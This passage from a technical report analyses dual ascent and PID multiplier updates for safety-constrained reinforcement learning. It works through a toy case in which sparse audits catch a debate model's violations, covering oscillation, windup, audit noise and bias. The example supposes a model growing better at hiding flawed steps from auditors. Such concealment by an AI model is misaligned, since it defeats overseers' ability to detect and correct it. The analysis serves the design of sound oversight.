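A prime marks a rate of change, and ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. The equation describes a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls the state towards the constraint, and A is the friction, or damping. Platt and Barr prove convergence with an energy argument. The sum of the kinetic energy ½|x′|² and the spring energy ½ηg² changes at the rate −x′ᵀAx′. If the state stays bounded and A is positive definite, meaning that motion in any direction meets friction, the energy falls until the state comes to rest on the constraint.

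In the debate example, let the model change its violation rate in proportion to the gain from one more violation, after the penalty: v′ = p(B − 100v − λ), where p is a learning speed. With λ′ = η(v − 0.01), the same steps give

v″ + 100pv′ + pη(v − 0.01) = 0.

The damping, 100p, comes entirely from the diminishing returns to violation. If every violation added the same reward, the damping would be zero and the rate would oscillate forever. If each violation added more reward than the last, the damping would be negative and the oscillations would grow. This is why dual ascent alternated between constant violation and none in that variant of the example.

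Platt and Barr's basic method oscillated without damping when they used it to recover a coded message from a noisy signal, a task whose objective was linear and therefore had no curvature. They had to add a quadratic penalty to make the method converge. They also note that as the constraint is strengthened, damped oscillations appear, then become faster and take longer to settle.

### Oscillation in Safety Gym

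Stooke and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in deep reinforcement learning. They trained simulated robots in Safety Gym with PPO and dual ascent, and saw cost oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the environments. In a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200 per episode, both the cost and λ oscillated throughout training.

They then varied the multiplier's step size over several orders of magnitude. On another task with the same robot, increasing it made the cost oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The debate equation predicts most of this. When η is large, the period of the oscillations and the height of the first peak in the violation rate are both roughly proportional to 1/√η, so a fourfold increase in η roughly halves them. The equation does not predict that the oscillations disappear, though small enough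 oscillations would be lost in training noise.

In the button-pressing task, the largest step size, 0.1, made the cost respond quickly but also lowered the long-run reward compared with a step size of 0.001 combined with damping. The program divided the policy update by 1 + λ, as Safe RLHF does, so the cost had a share of λ/(1 + λ) in each update. Over the first 500 iterations, the fast multiplier made this share swing back and forth between its extremes. Stooke and colleagues infer that these swings reduced the reward, because steadier control let the robot learn about reward in every iteration.

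In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) show that if the policy stays fixed and λ can take any value up to a cap, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian is zero when the cost is below the limit and equal to the cap when it is above. This holds even if the cost estimate is exact. A multiplier that moved fast enough to reach this minimum at every iteration would jump between zero and the cap whenever the cost crossed the limit. In the debate example, with a cap of 50, the model would train for zero violations whenever the rate was above 1% and on unpenalised reward whenever it was below.

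The evidence from Safety Gym comes from costs that are easy to measure. In each iteration, Stooke and colleagues complete about 13 episodes of 1,000 steps, fewer than the debate developer's 20 audits. But each episode gives a count of unsafe steps, typically in the tens or hundreds, while an audit gives only a 0 or a 1. Stooke and colleagues could therefore let the multiplier change much faster than the developer can.

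Using different multipliers for different situations can make the oscillation worse. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network that outputs a different λ for every state. They report severe oscillations when dual ascent updates this network, because an overshoot in one state spreads to similar states. A developer who sets a separate limit for debates about drug doses, as suggested earlier, could avoid this spread by storing the two multipliers as separate numbers.

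### The price of learning a new multiplier

A small η avoids violent swings but has a cost of its own. As with the earlier climb from 0 to 9, raising λ by Δλ without clipping requires excesses that add up to

Δλ/η.

When B rises from 10 to 12, λ has to rise from 9 to 11. With η = 2.5, the excesses must add up to 2/2.5 = 0.8. At 1,000 debates per iteration, that is 800 violations beyond the 10 per iteration that the limit allows. The auditors examine one debate in 50, so they see about 16 of these 800.

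The total of 800 violations does not depend on how fast the model adapts. A model that responds slowly to the penalty spends more iterations above the limit, but λ also rises faster during those iterations, so the total is the same. The total also does not depend on the number of audits. With 40 audits per iteration, the auditors would see 32 of the violations instead of 16, but λ responds to the measured rate, not the count, so there would still be 800. Extra audits reduce the total only if they allow the developer to raise η safely. With η = 20, the total falls to 100 violations, of which the auditors see two.

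Åström and Murray derive the same relation for control systems in general. After a lasting disturbance, the accumulated error is inversely proportional to the strength of the integral control, and they use it to measure how well a controller rejects disturbances. In the debate example, the disturbance is the model's growing skill at hiding flawed steps. If B rises throughout training, λ has to follow it, and every unit of the rise adds excess violations. If B rises by 0.01 per iteration, an η of 2.5 leaves an excess of 0.01/2.5, or 0.4 percentage points, for as long as the rise continues.

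The number of excess violations also depends on the scale of the reward. If the developer multiplied every reward by 10, λ would have to rise from 90 to 110, and with η = 2.5 there would be 8,000 excess violations. Stooke and colleagues confirmed this sensitivity in Safety Gym, where multiplying the rewards by 10 had the same effect on training as dividing the controller's settings by 10. A step size that works for one reward function may therefore be far too small for another.

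Raising λ by Δλ takes a net excess of Δλ/η over the limit. The excess is net because a violation rate below the limit lowers λ and cancels earlier excess. If the loop oscillates, the excesses above the limit add up to more than Δλ/η, and periods below the limit offset the difference. Stooke and colleagues avoid this cancellation by measuring safety during training as the sum of only the excesses above the limit.

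### How much delay the loop tolerates

The debate equation can show how large η may be before oscillation starts. Suppose that for any fixed λ, the violation rate approaches v₀ − kλ with a time constant of τ iterations, which means that it covers about 63% of the remaining distance every τ iterations. In the debate example, v₀ is B/100 and k is 1/100. The two rules are

τv′ = v₀ − kλ − v and λ′ = η(v − d),

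and they combine into

τv″ + v′ + ηk(v − d) = 0.

The solutions are built from exponentials eˢᵗ, where s satisfies τs² + s + ηk = 0. The quadratic formula gives

s = (−1 ± √(1 − 4τηk))/(2τ).

When the number under the root is negative, s is complex and the rate oscillates. This happens when

ηk > 1/(4τ).

With τ = 10, the threshold for ηk is 0.025, which corresponds to η = 2.5. Above it, a larger η makes the swings faster, but they die out at the same rate because the real part of s stays at −1/(2τ). In this model, the swings die out however large η is, as long as the measurement is current.

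Now suppose that the program smooths the audits with an exponential moving average. In each iteration, the averaged rate m moves a fraction 1/T of the way towards the newest measurement, so the average age of the audits in it is about T iterations. This adds a third rule, Tm′ = v − m, and λ now follows m instead of v. The equation for s becomes

τTs³ + (τ + T)s² + s + ηk = 0.

With τ = 10 and T = 15, oscillation begins when ηk exceeds about 0.012, or when η exceeds about 1.2. Averaging has therefore cut the largest step size that avoids oscillation by about half. It also introduces a second threshold. By the standard stability test for cubic equations, the swings grow instead of dying out when

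ηk > 1/τ + 1/T,

which here is 0.167, or an η of 16.7. These formulas treat training as continuous. If each quantity responds in whole iterations to the others' previous values, instability begins slightly earlier, at about 0.14.

λ lags the measured rate by a quarter of a cycle. Averaging makes the measured rate lag the true rate, and the policy lags λ because it takes time to adapt. At the second threshold, these last two lags add up to another quarter of a cycle, so each correction arrives half a cycle late. The penalty is then highest when the rate is already falling, which makes the swing larger. Without averaging, the policy's lag never quite reaches a quarter of a cycle, so the swings cannot grow.

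The table shows what happens when B jumps from 10 to 12 in a loop that had settled at λ = 9 and a rate of 1%, with τ = 10. The last column counts only violations above the limit.

| η | Averaging | Highest violation rate | Highest λ | Excess violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | None | 2.5% | 11.0 | 800 |
| 2.5 | T = 15 | 2.7% | 11.2 | 910 |
| 20 | None | 1.9% | 11.6 | 140 |
| 20 | T = 15 | 2.3% | 13.1 | No end |

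An η of 20 worked well when the model adapted immediately, and it still works fairly well when the model needs time to adapt but the measurement is current. When the measurement is averaged, λ never settles. It swings between about 9.5 and 13, and the violation rate swings between almost zero and a little over 2%, in cycles of about 80 iterations. The swings stop growing only because the violation rate cannot fall below zero.

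A developer might not notice the oscillation, because λ returns to the same value after each cycle, so the excesses and shortfalls cancel and the long-run violation rate is exactly 1%. The moving average also shrinks the swings to about two-thirds of their true size. But the final policy depends on where in the cycle training stops.

Averaging with T = 15 would cut the standard error of a measured 1% rate from 2.2 percentage points to about 0.4. But to avoid oscillation, the developer then has to lower η from 2.5 to about 1.2, so moving λ from 9 to 11 takes about 1,700 excess violations instead of 800. Åström and Murray's rule of thumb, which accepts an overshoot of about 4%, leads to a similar comparison. The rule sets ηk to 1 divided by twice the total lag. Averaging raises the lag from 10 iterations to 25, which lowers η from 5 to 2 and raises the number of excess violations needed for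 the same move from 400 to 1,000.

Late audit results have much the same effect as averaged ones. If results arrive L iterations late and the model otherwise adapts at once, the multiplier starts to oscillate at ηk = 1/(eL) and becomes unstable at ηk = π/(2L), according to the standard theory of delayed feedback. For a delay of 10 iterations, these thresholds are η = 3.7 and η = 15.7.

Work on momentum offers some independent support. An optimizer with momentum adds a fraction β of its previous step to the current one. Applying momentum to λ is equivalent to dual ascent on a moving average of the excess, with T about 1/(1 − β). Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, show that momentum raises λ more strongly than plain dual ascent when the violation is shrinking, and less strongly when it is growing. They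 suggest that this backwards response may explain why momentum fails in constrained optimization. Their experiments support the direction of the effect but do not establish its size. In a test that pruned an image classifier, momentum with β = 0.3 overshot about as much as plain dual ascent. This is unsurprising, because a β of 0.3 averages over fewer than two updates.

Real training will not follow the linear model closely. The developer does not know k or τ, and both can change as the model learns. Åström and Murray note that integral control can stabilise any stable system if the designer accepts a slow enough response. Yu and colleagues prove that their own multiplier rule with delayed updates converges if the policy's sensitivity to λ, multiplied by λ's sensitivity to the policy, is below 1. Their proof covers policies stored as tables, not neural networks. So a small enough η will usually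 avoid oscillation, but the excess violations needed to move λ by a given amount grow in proportion to 1/η.

### Windup

The linear model assumes that the policy always responds to λ, if slowly, but sometimes the policy cannot respond for a while. It may not yet have learned any other way to win, or λ may already be so large that raising it has little effect. Safe RLHF causes the second problem by dividing its objective by 1 + λ, so the weight on cost cannot exceed 100%. Meanwhile, the excess keeps adding to λ. Engineers call this windup, and the accumulated sum must shrink before the controller behaves normally again.

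A limit close to zero makes λ fall very slowly after an overshoot. Suppose that the limit is 1%, B is 10, η is 2.5 and the model is stuck at a violation rate of 10% for its first 100 iterations. λ rises by 2.5 × 0.09 = 0.225 per iteration and reaches 22.5, although the right value is 9. When the model responds, it stops violating completely. But the measured rate cannot go below zero, so it is at most one percentage point under the limit, and λ falls by at most 0.025 per iteration. λ takes 500 iterations to get back to 10, where the model starts to violate again. Meanwhile, the model gives up all the reward that the limit would have allowed it to earn from violations. Any honest step that an auditor mistakes for a violation also incurs too large a penalty, two and a half times the right one at first and about 1.1 times at the end.

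Peng and colleagues describe a more extreme form of the same asymmetry. Their target was a 99.9% probability of safety, so even a perfectly safe policy lowers the accumulated sum by only 0.001 per iteration. They say that an unsafe initial policy inflates the sum and leaves the agent overly cautious for a long time. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) also warns that the sum grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe.

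Sohrabi and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy in their pruning test, which limited each layer of a network to 30% of its original density. The network began well above the limit. With dual ascent, λ had grown too large by the time the network met the limit, so the layers finished between 5 and 28 percentage points below it. This network classified 84.1% of test images correctly, compared with 86.2% for a network that used a damped multiplier and stayed close to the limit.

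Windup can also happen in the other direction. Centorrino and colleagues point out that an accumulated sum with no lower bound keeps falling while a system stays strictly within a limit. If B were 0.5, the debate model would violate in 0.5% of debates without any penalty. The sum would fall by 0.0125 per iteration and reach −5 after 400 iterations. If B then jumped to 12, the sum would have to climb back to zero before any penalty applied, and the model would commit 2,000 additional violations in the meantime. Clipping the sum at zero prevents this delay.

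A cap on λ limits how far it can wind up. Platt and Barr suggested one for constraints that contradict each other, whose multipliers would otherwise grow without bound. A cap only shortens the recovery, since in the debate example λ would still need 400 iterations to fall from a cap of 20 to 10. Programs that store the sum separately from λ must also stop the sum from growing once λ reaches the cap. *BCPPO* (2026) freezes the stored sum while λ is at its cap and the excess is positive, or while λ is at zero and the excess is negative. It proves that the sum cannot grow during these periods, but not that training converges.

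Peng and colleagues instead slow or stop the accumulation whenever the excess is large. This rule relies on a second term in their update that responds directly to the current excess. In plain dual ascent, which lacks that term, the same rule could freeze λ at zero while the model violated in 10% of debates. The 2022 paper on distributional reinforcement learning replaces the sum with a weighted average of past excesses. That also prevents windup, but it loses the main advantage of integral control, because the average stays positive only if the excess does. So λ can remain at 11 only if the model keeps exceeding the limit.

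The most drastic remedy is to reset λ to zero as soon as the system complies. In Sohrabi and colleagues' pruning test, where the program could calculate the density exactly, the resets removed the overshoot and left the layers at most 1.2 points above the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that an inexact measurement can trigger a reset while the constraint still needs a penalty. With 20 audits per iteration, a debate model whose violation rate is three times the limit would still show no violations, and so trigger a reset, in more than half of iterations.

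## How sampling noise moves the multiplier

With 20 audits per iteration, the measured violation rate usually differs from the true rate. Dual ascent adds up the measured excesses over the limit, so it adds up their errors too. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stored multiplier as a memory in which noise from each batch can accumulate. An unrepresentative batch therefore affects λ until later audits correct it.

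### Slow declines and sudden jumps

Suppose the auditors make no mistakes, so the only error comes from which debates they happen to check. With a 1% limit, a clean batch lowers λ by 0.01η, a batch with one finding raises it by 0.04η, and a batch with two raises it by 0.09η. If the true rate is exactly 1%, about 82% of batches are clean, and the decreases and increases cancel on average. λ typically falls for four or five iterations and then jumps.

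The drift in λ matters because the model responds to it. Suppose B = 10, η = 20, and the model adapts immediately, violating at a rate of (10 − λ)/100. If λ starts at 9, the next five batches are all clean about a quarter of the time. When that happens, λ falls to 8 and the true violation rate doubles to 2%. One finding in the next batch would raise λ to 8.8. Two would raise it to 9.8 and cut the rate to 0.2%. λ tends to return to 9 because a higher violation rate makes findings more likely.

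A stricter limit makes λ's upward and downward steps more unequal. If the limit is 0.1%, a clean batch lowers λ by 0.001η and a finding raises it by 0.049η. When the policy's violation rate equals that limit, auditors find a violation about once in 50 iterations, so λ would jump about six times in a run of 300.

Clean batches are weak evidence of compliance, but they allow the update to lower the multiplier. Liu, Hu and colleagues point out that a rule that counts only positive excesses cannot lower a multiplier that has become too high. In the debate example, such a rule would raise λ by an average of 0.008η per iteration at a true violation rate of exactly 1%, and would keep raising it until the model stopped violating the constraint.

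### The trade-off between speed and steadiness

A smaller η makes the jumps smaller but also slows the response to a real change. For a model that adapts at once, we can calculate the trade-off, ignoring clipping at zero. Let x be the true excess v − d, let e be the audit error, and let k be the fall in the violation rate for each unit of λ, which is 1/100 here. One update changes the excess to

(1 − ηk)x − ηke.

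Without the error, the excess shrinks by a fraction ηk per iteration, so the response time is about 1/(ηk) iterations. Near the limit, the error has a variance of d(1 − d)/n. Once the process has settled, the variance V of the violation rate is the same before and after an update, so

V = (1 − ηk)²V + (ηk)²d(1 − d)/n.

When ηk is small, this gives

V = ηk · d(1 − d)/(2n).

Halving η therefore halves the variance and doubles the response time. The table applies the formulas to the debate example with 20 audits per iteration. The last column repeats the earlier result that raising λ by 2 requires an accumulated excess of 2/η, at 1,000 debates per iteration.

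| η | Response time | Typical wander of the violation rate | Excess violations when B rises from 10 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 iterations | 0.70 points | 100 |
| 10 | 10 iterations | 0.50 points | 200 |
| 2.5 | 40 iterations | 0.25 points | 800 |
| 1 | 100 iterations | 0.16 points | 2,000 |

Let r be the largest wander that the developer will tolerate, as a fraction of the limit. Setting V to (rd)² and rearranging gives the number of audits that must fall within one response time:

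n/(ηk) = (1 − d)/(2r²d).

With r = 0.5, this is about 200 audits for a limit of 1% and 2,000 for a limit of 0.1%. Both sets of audits will contain about two violations, because the number of violations needed is roughly 1/(2r²) whatever the limit is. A developer who wants to keep the rate within about 10% of the limit needs to find 50 violations per response time, which takes about 5,000 audits at a limit of 1%.

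The formula fixes the total number of audits but not how the developer divides them among iterations. With 40 audits per iteration instead of 20, the loop can respond in half as many iterations at the same steadiness, but it uses the same total number of audits.

Averaging the audits before they reach λ does not improve the trade-off. λ is already a running sum, so an error that enters gradually ends up moving it just as far as one that enters at once. In the linear model from the previous section, V is the same with or without a moving average if the policy adapts at once. If the policy has a lag of τ and the average a lag of T, V is larger by a factor of

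1/(1 − ηk/(1/τ + 1/T)).

With τ = 10, T = 15 and η = 10, the factor is 2.5, and the typical wander grows from 0.50 to 0.79 points. The factor becomes infinite at the step size where the oscillations start to grow even without noise.

### Clipping turns noise into a bias

Random audit errors average to zero, but their effect on λ may not, because λ cannot go below zero. Suppose the model violates in 0.5% of debates and the developer holds the policy fixed. This rate is below the limit, so λ would fall to zero and stay there if measurements were exact. With 20 audits, each violation found raises λ above zero for a while, and clean batches cannot push it below zero to compensate.

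The average can be worked out from the square of the update. Let X be the measured excess and U the amount that clipping adds back, so that the new λ is λ + ηX + U. Whenever U is positive, the new λ is zero, so their product is always zero. Moving U to the other side and squaring gives

(new λ)² + U² = λ² + 2ηλX + η²X².

Over a long run, the averages of (new λ)² and λ² are equal and cancel. Three averages remain:

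- X averages −0.005 and does not depend on the current λ, so λX averages −0.005 times the average λ.
- X² averages its variance plus its squared mean, 0.005 × 0.995/20 + 0.005² = 0.000274.
- λ moves in multiples of 0.01η, so clipping always adds back exactly 0.01η. It has to offset an average fall of 0.005η per iteration, so it acts in half of all iterations, and U² averages 0.00005η².

The average λ is therefore

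(0.000274 − 0.00005)η/(2 × 0.005) = 0.0224η.

With η = 20, this is 0.45. The bias grows as the violation rate approaches the limit. At a fixed rate of 0.9%, the same steps give 0.22η, or 4.4. More audits reduce the bias. With 100 audits per iteration, the average at a rate of 0.5% falls to 0.0025η.

A model that responds to λ limits the bias, because it violates less when λ is high. If B = 0.5, the model would violate in 0.5% of debates without a penalty, but with η = 20 and an immediate response, it violates in about 0.37% on average. Clipping only adds to λ, so it can push the long-run violation rate below the limit but not above it. The developer therefore loses some reward that the limit would have allowed, but no safety. Clipping hardly matters when the right penalty is 9 and λ varies by less than 1. Because of clipping, a positive λ in a training log is weak evidence that the constraint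 binds.

### A bias that smaller steps do not remove

Some update rules respond to the current excess as well as to the sum of past ones. An augmented rule stores a multiplier u and applies the penalty

λ = max(0, u + ρ × excess),

where ρ is a fixed scale. The policy trains against λ, and u then moves part of the way towards λ. If u moved the whole way, the rule would be ordinary dual ascent with a step size of ρ. Liu, Hu and colleagues build their method on partial moves, with optional filters, because a full move can pass all the noise in λ on to the stored multiplier.

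This kind of rule can settle in the wrong place, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibrium bias and convergence in augmented primal–dual dynamics with sampled constraints*. Let s be u plus ρ times the true excess, and let ε be ρ times the audit error. The error averages zero, but the "max" keeps the positive values of s + ε and replaces the negative ones with zero. Since max(0, t) equals (t + |t|)/2, the average penalty exceeds the correct one by

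b(s) = (E|s + ε| − |s|)/2,

where E denotes the average over the errors. The bias is never negative, so noise can only raise the average penalty. It vanishes if the error never carries s + ε across zero. If s is exactly zero, any error at all produces a bias.

In the debate example with B = 10, the right multiplier is 9 and the excess is zero, so s = 9. A clean batch gives the lowest possible measurement and subtracts 0.01ρ from s, so there is no bias unless ρ is above 900. With B = 0.5, the right multiplier is zero and s is −0.005ρ. A single finding then raises s + ε to 0.04ρ, so any positive ρ causes a bias. If the developer holds the policy at a rate of 0.5% and moves u in very small steps, u settles at about 0.0045ρ instead of zero.

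Liu, Chen and colleagues give an example in which the policy also settles in the wrong place. The task is to minimize ½x² − x while keeping x at or below zero, and each measurement of x is off by +2 or −2 with equal probability. The right answer is x = 0 with a multiplier of 1. At x = −0.5, u = 1.5 and ρ = 1, the quantity inside the "max" is 3 or −1, so the penalty is 3 or 0 and averages 1.5. That average equals u and exactly balances the slope of the objective, so neither u nor x moves on average. The point is stable, so small disturbances die out. In 32 simulated runs of 20,000 updates each, x finished at −0.497 on average. The average penalty stays positive even though x is well below its limit, which complementary slackness rules out at a true optimum.

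Smaller steps do not reduce the bias, because the step size only determines how far u moves towards λ, and the "max" has already acted on the noise at its full scale, ρ. Taking many small steps averages the penalties accurately, but that average is biased. In ordinary dual ascent, η multiplies the measurement inside the "max", so a smaller η also shrinks the noise there, which is why the clipping bias of 0.0224η disappears as η goes to zero.

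Averaging the measurements before they enter the "max" helps, and the paper proposes keeping a running estimate of the constraint value. A simpler test in the same paper used four constraints and 20,000 noisy measurements per run. At the larger of two noise levels, an augmented rule that used one measurement per update missed the best objective value by 0.37 on average. Averaging the measurements in groups of four cut the error to 0.10, although the rule then made only a quarter as many updates. Both versions satisfied the constraints. Ordinary dual ascent with single measurements had an error of only 0.006 but slightly exceeded the constraints. This is a reason for a developer with few audits to prefer the ordinary rule unless a steadier estimate is available.

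### The same audits also steer the policy

The policy update multiplies λ by a cost slope estimated from the same 20 audits, so noise enters the loop through both λ and the slope. After a batch with no violations, the estimated slope is zero. The calculations so far leave out the noise in the slope because they assume that the model responds to λ correctly.

The slope is much noisier than λ. With η = 2.5, λ typically varies by 0.25 around 9, or about 3%. The penalty is zero in 82% of iterations and at least five times its average in the rest, because a single finding in 20 audits gives a measured violation rate of 5%.

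Suppose that in each iteration the model moves a tenth of the way towards the violation rate that would earn the most reward under that iteration's penalty. After a clean batch that target is 10%, so the model's rate rises from 1% to 1.9%. After one finding, the penalty acts like 45 instead of 9. The target given by (B − λ)/100 is then −35%, and a tenth of the way there from 1% is a fall of 3.6 points, more than enough to stop violations completely. These changes would average out to zero if the rate could go negative, but each is about as large as the limit on the violation rate or larger.

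Smaller policy updates would average out the noise. If τ is the policy's response time in iterations, the calculation that gave V now gives a second variance, which adds to the first:

(kλ/d)² · d(1 − d)/(2nτ).

Here kλ is the amount by which the penalty lowers the violation rate. In this example it is 9 points, or nine times the limit, so the policy needs 9² = 81 times as many audits per response time as λ does. For r = 0.5, that is about 16,000 audits, or 800 iterations. If B were 20, the penalty would have to lower the rate by 19 points, and the factor would be 19² = 361.

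The figure of 200 audits is therefore a minimum, because it assumes the policy gets an accurate cost slope from another source, such as a cost model. The toy model may exaggerate the problem, because a network may learn to avoid a whole class of flawed steps from one example. Many algorithms also limit how far one batch can move the policy, but that limit can introduce a bias if it shortens the rare, large corrections more than the frequent, small rises, as CPO's trust region did after empty batches.

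### Experiments with fewer labels

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of audits per multiplier update while updating λ directly from the raw audit results. The closest experiments limit how many episodes an evaluator labels, then use the labels to train a model that scores every episode. λ is updated from those scores, so its noise comes mostly from the model's errors.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) tested such a system, using a multiplier and PPO, on 12 simulated robot tasks. An episode was acceptable if it contained no more than 25 unsafe steps. The learner saw only labels, given at regular checkpoints, for whether an episode was still acceptable. It did not see the unsafe steps or the limit. Its target was for 90% of episodes to be acceptable.

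In the main tests, the system used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled episodes per run. The researchers then capped this at 1,000, which is 5% to 10% of the episodes in a run. The average cost stayed below 25 on all 12 tasks, but reward usually fell, for example from 2,211 to 1,657 for a two-legged walker. Final costs also varied more across the eight runs on eight of the 12 tasks. On one navigation task, the average was 22.1 with a standard deviation of 17.7, so some of those runs very probably finished above 25.

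These results are more encouraging than the calculations for the debate example, but the system had three advantages. The checkpoints gave 20 to 50 labels per episode, and the researchers trained the scoring model on existing labelled data before reinforcement learning began. The system also replaced the 90% target with a stricter condition that is easier to optimise, which left a margin for error. PPO with a multiplier and exact costs had no such margin, and its average cost was above 25 on five of the 12 tasks.

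Low and colleagues' standard method selects the episodes with the most uncertain scores for labeling. They also tried selecting 1,000 episodes at random. Average costs then exceeded the limit on two of the twelve tasks, reaching 31.1 for a one-legged hopper and 30.8 for a rolling ball. On the other ten, random selection met the limit, as the standard method did. They report that random selection often led to oscillation or late compliance. The comparison keeps the number of labels fixed, so it cannot test the trade-off formula.

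Wrong labels did more damage. The researchers flipped a share of the labels on four tasks, again with 1,000 labelled episodes.

| Labels flipped | Four-legged robot, speed limit | Hopper | Four-legged robot, narrow track | Car, narrow track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 5% | 15.9 | 33.9 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| 10% | 24.4 | 27.3 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 17.2 | 49.0 | 25.8 | 27.4 |

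The paper's conclusion that costs stay near or below the limit with up to 10% of labels flipped holds for three tasks, but not for the hopper, which was already a third over the limit at 5%. At 20%, the spread between runs on every task was at least three times as large as with correct labels.

In a test with a human evaluator, the team trained a simulated running robot to stay upright for 150 steps, using 100 labelled episodes per run. The robot succeeded in 67% of test episodes with the team's method, compared with 50% with the method of Chirra and colleagues and 33% with a simpler one. The test had only three runs, with ten test episodes each. Even with the best method, the robot failed in a third of episodes, far more than the 1% that the debate developer wants.

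The timing of the labels may matter as well as their number. Chirra and colleagues tested several selection methods with the same budget of 2,000 labelled episodes, spread either evenly over training or mostly over the early rounds. The early schedule worked better, although each result averages only three runs. Their own method, which labels only unfamiliar episodes, used about 1,950 labels and did better than either schedule. Early labelling suits a cost model because the model retains what it has learned. It would suit raw audits less well, because λ has to be adjusted as the policy changes until training ends.

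Batch size is easier to vary in simulation, where measurements don't depend on audits. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) compared batch sizes for an augmented Lagrangian method on simulated navigation tasks. On one maze, the success rate rose from 64.6% with batches of 256 to between 77% and 80% with batches of 2,048 to 8,192, after the researchers retuned ρ and another setting for each size. They suggest that larger batches give better estimates of constraint violations. But larger batches also improve the estimate of the objective, and the constraints in this method are consistency conditions on predicted rewards rather than limits on unsafe behaviour.

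In other work, researchers choose how much data to use for each update but don't test the effect of that choice. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) used a multiplier method as a baseline and updated λ from a single completed episode on some robot tasks and from a window of ten on others. The tasks with the longer window also had a multiplier learning rate one-tenth as large and a different update schedule, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the window. Researchers could easily test this effect directly in the same simulators by hiding the exact costs, revealing whether an episode was a violation for only n randomly chosen episodes per iteration, and varying n and η separately.

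## Update rules that damp oscillation

Dual ascent overshoots because λ depends only on the sum of past excesses, so it keeps rising until the violation rate is back at the limit. Other update rules also use the size of the current excess, whether it is growing or shrinking, or the spread of costs between episodes. In every experiment in this section, a program measured the cost directly rather than through occasional audits, so the calculations for rare audits have to come from the debate example.

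### Penalising the current excess

Stooke and colleagues set λ with a PID controller, a standard tool of control engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. After each batch, their program calculates

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Here Δ is the measured excess over the limit. I is the running sum of excesses, clipped at zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed weights. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is dual ascent with η = K_I.

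The proportional term K_P·Δ shrinks as soon as the excess does, while the sum is still growing. In the debate example, it changes the earlier equation for the violation rate to

τv″ + (1 + kK_P)v′ + kK_I(v − d) = 0,

and the rate oscillates only if kK_I exceeds (1 + kK_P)²/(4τ). With k = 1/100 and τ = 10, a K_P of 100 doubles the damping and raises the largest K_I without oscillation from 2.5 to 10. The proportional term is zero at the limit, so the sum must still supply the whole of the final λ. When B rises from 10 to 12, that takes 200 excess violations at a K_I of 10, compared with 800 at 2.5.

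The proportional term can also supply damping that the task lacks. In the variant where each violation gains more than the last, dual ascent alternated between constant violation and none. A K_P above 100 makes the penalty rise faster with the violation rate than the gain does, so the model can settle at 1%, provided it changes only a little in each iteration. Stooke and colleagues derive the general result from Platt and Barr's equation. The proportional term adds K_P∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix, which can never reduce the damping. Platt and Barr's quadratic penalty has a similar effect but also adds a term that can reduce damping if the constraint is curved.

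The derivative term K_D·∂ raises λ while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. In the debate equation, it replaces τ with τ + kK_D during a rise, which acts like extra mass and makes the violation rate climb more slowly. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability. They apply the term only when the cost is rising, so that it never slows a fall.

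### What one audit finding does

Suppose the developer uses K_I = 10 and K_P = K_D = 100, and the integral term K_I·I is 9 after a run of clean batches. The next batch of 20 audits contains one finding, and the batch after that is clean.

| Batch | Measured rate | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 9.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| One finding | 5% | 9.4 | +4.0 | +5.0 | 18.4 |
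| Clean | 0% | 9.3 | −1.0 | 0 | 8.3 |

Dual ascent alone would have moved λ from 9.0 to 9.4 and back to 9.3. With the extra terms, λ more than doubles for one iteration.

The spike is short but does disproportionate harm because of when it occurs. The estimated cost slope is zero after a clean batch, so λ affects the model only in iterations with a finding, when the proportional and derivative terms are at their highest. Together they add about 9 to the penalty on each violation found, which is all the penalty required when B is 10. The integral term would fall towards zero, and the model would violate in only about 0.5% of debates, half the rate the limit allows.

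Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms because their cost estimates were noisy. At each update, their moving averages keep 95% of the old value for the proportional term and 90% for the derivative term. They also measured the rise in cost over 15 iterations instead of one. These settings shrink the spike in the debate example from 10 to 0.75, but they make the proportional term respond late. The table shows the effect when B jumps from 10 to 12, with K_I = 10 and no derivative term. Only the last column includes audit noise.

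| Proportional term | Highest violation rate | Lowest rate afterwards | Rise in λ from one finding, compared with a clean batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| K_P = 100, unsmoothed | 1.7% | 1.0% | 5.5 |
| K_P = 100, smoothed | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.75 |

Smoothing removes most of the spike. It keeps more than half of the reduction in undershoot but loses most of the reduction in the first peak.

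Damping also does little to make the violation rate steadier when the audits are noisy. Suppose an accurate cost slope is available from another source, such as a cost model, and ignore clipping. The calculation that gave the variance V for dual ascent now gives

V = (kK_I + (kK_P)²/τ)/(2(1 + kK_P)) · d(1 − d)/n.

With 20 audits and K_I = 10, the violation rate typically wanders by 0.50 percentage points without a proportional term. The wander falls to 0.45 points at a K_P of about 40, returns to 0.50 at 100 and reaches 0.79 at 300. A proportional term can remove the overshoot after a real change, but the developer still needs about as many audits to hold the rate steady.

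### PID with fully measured costs

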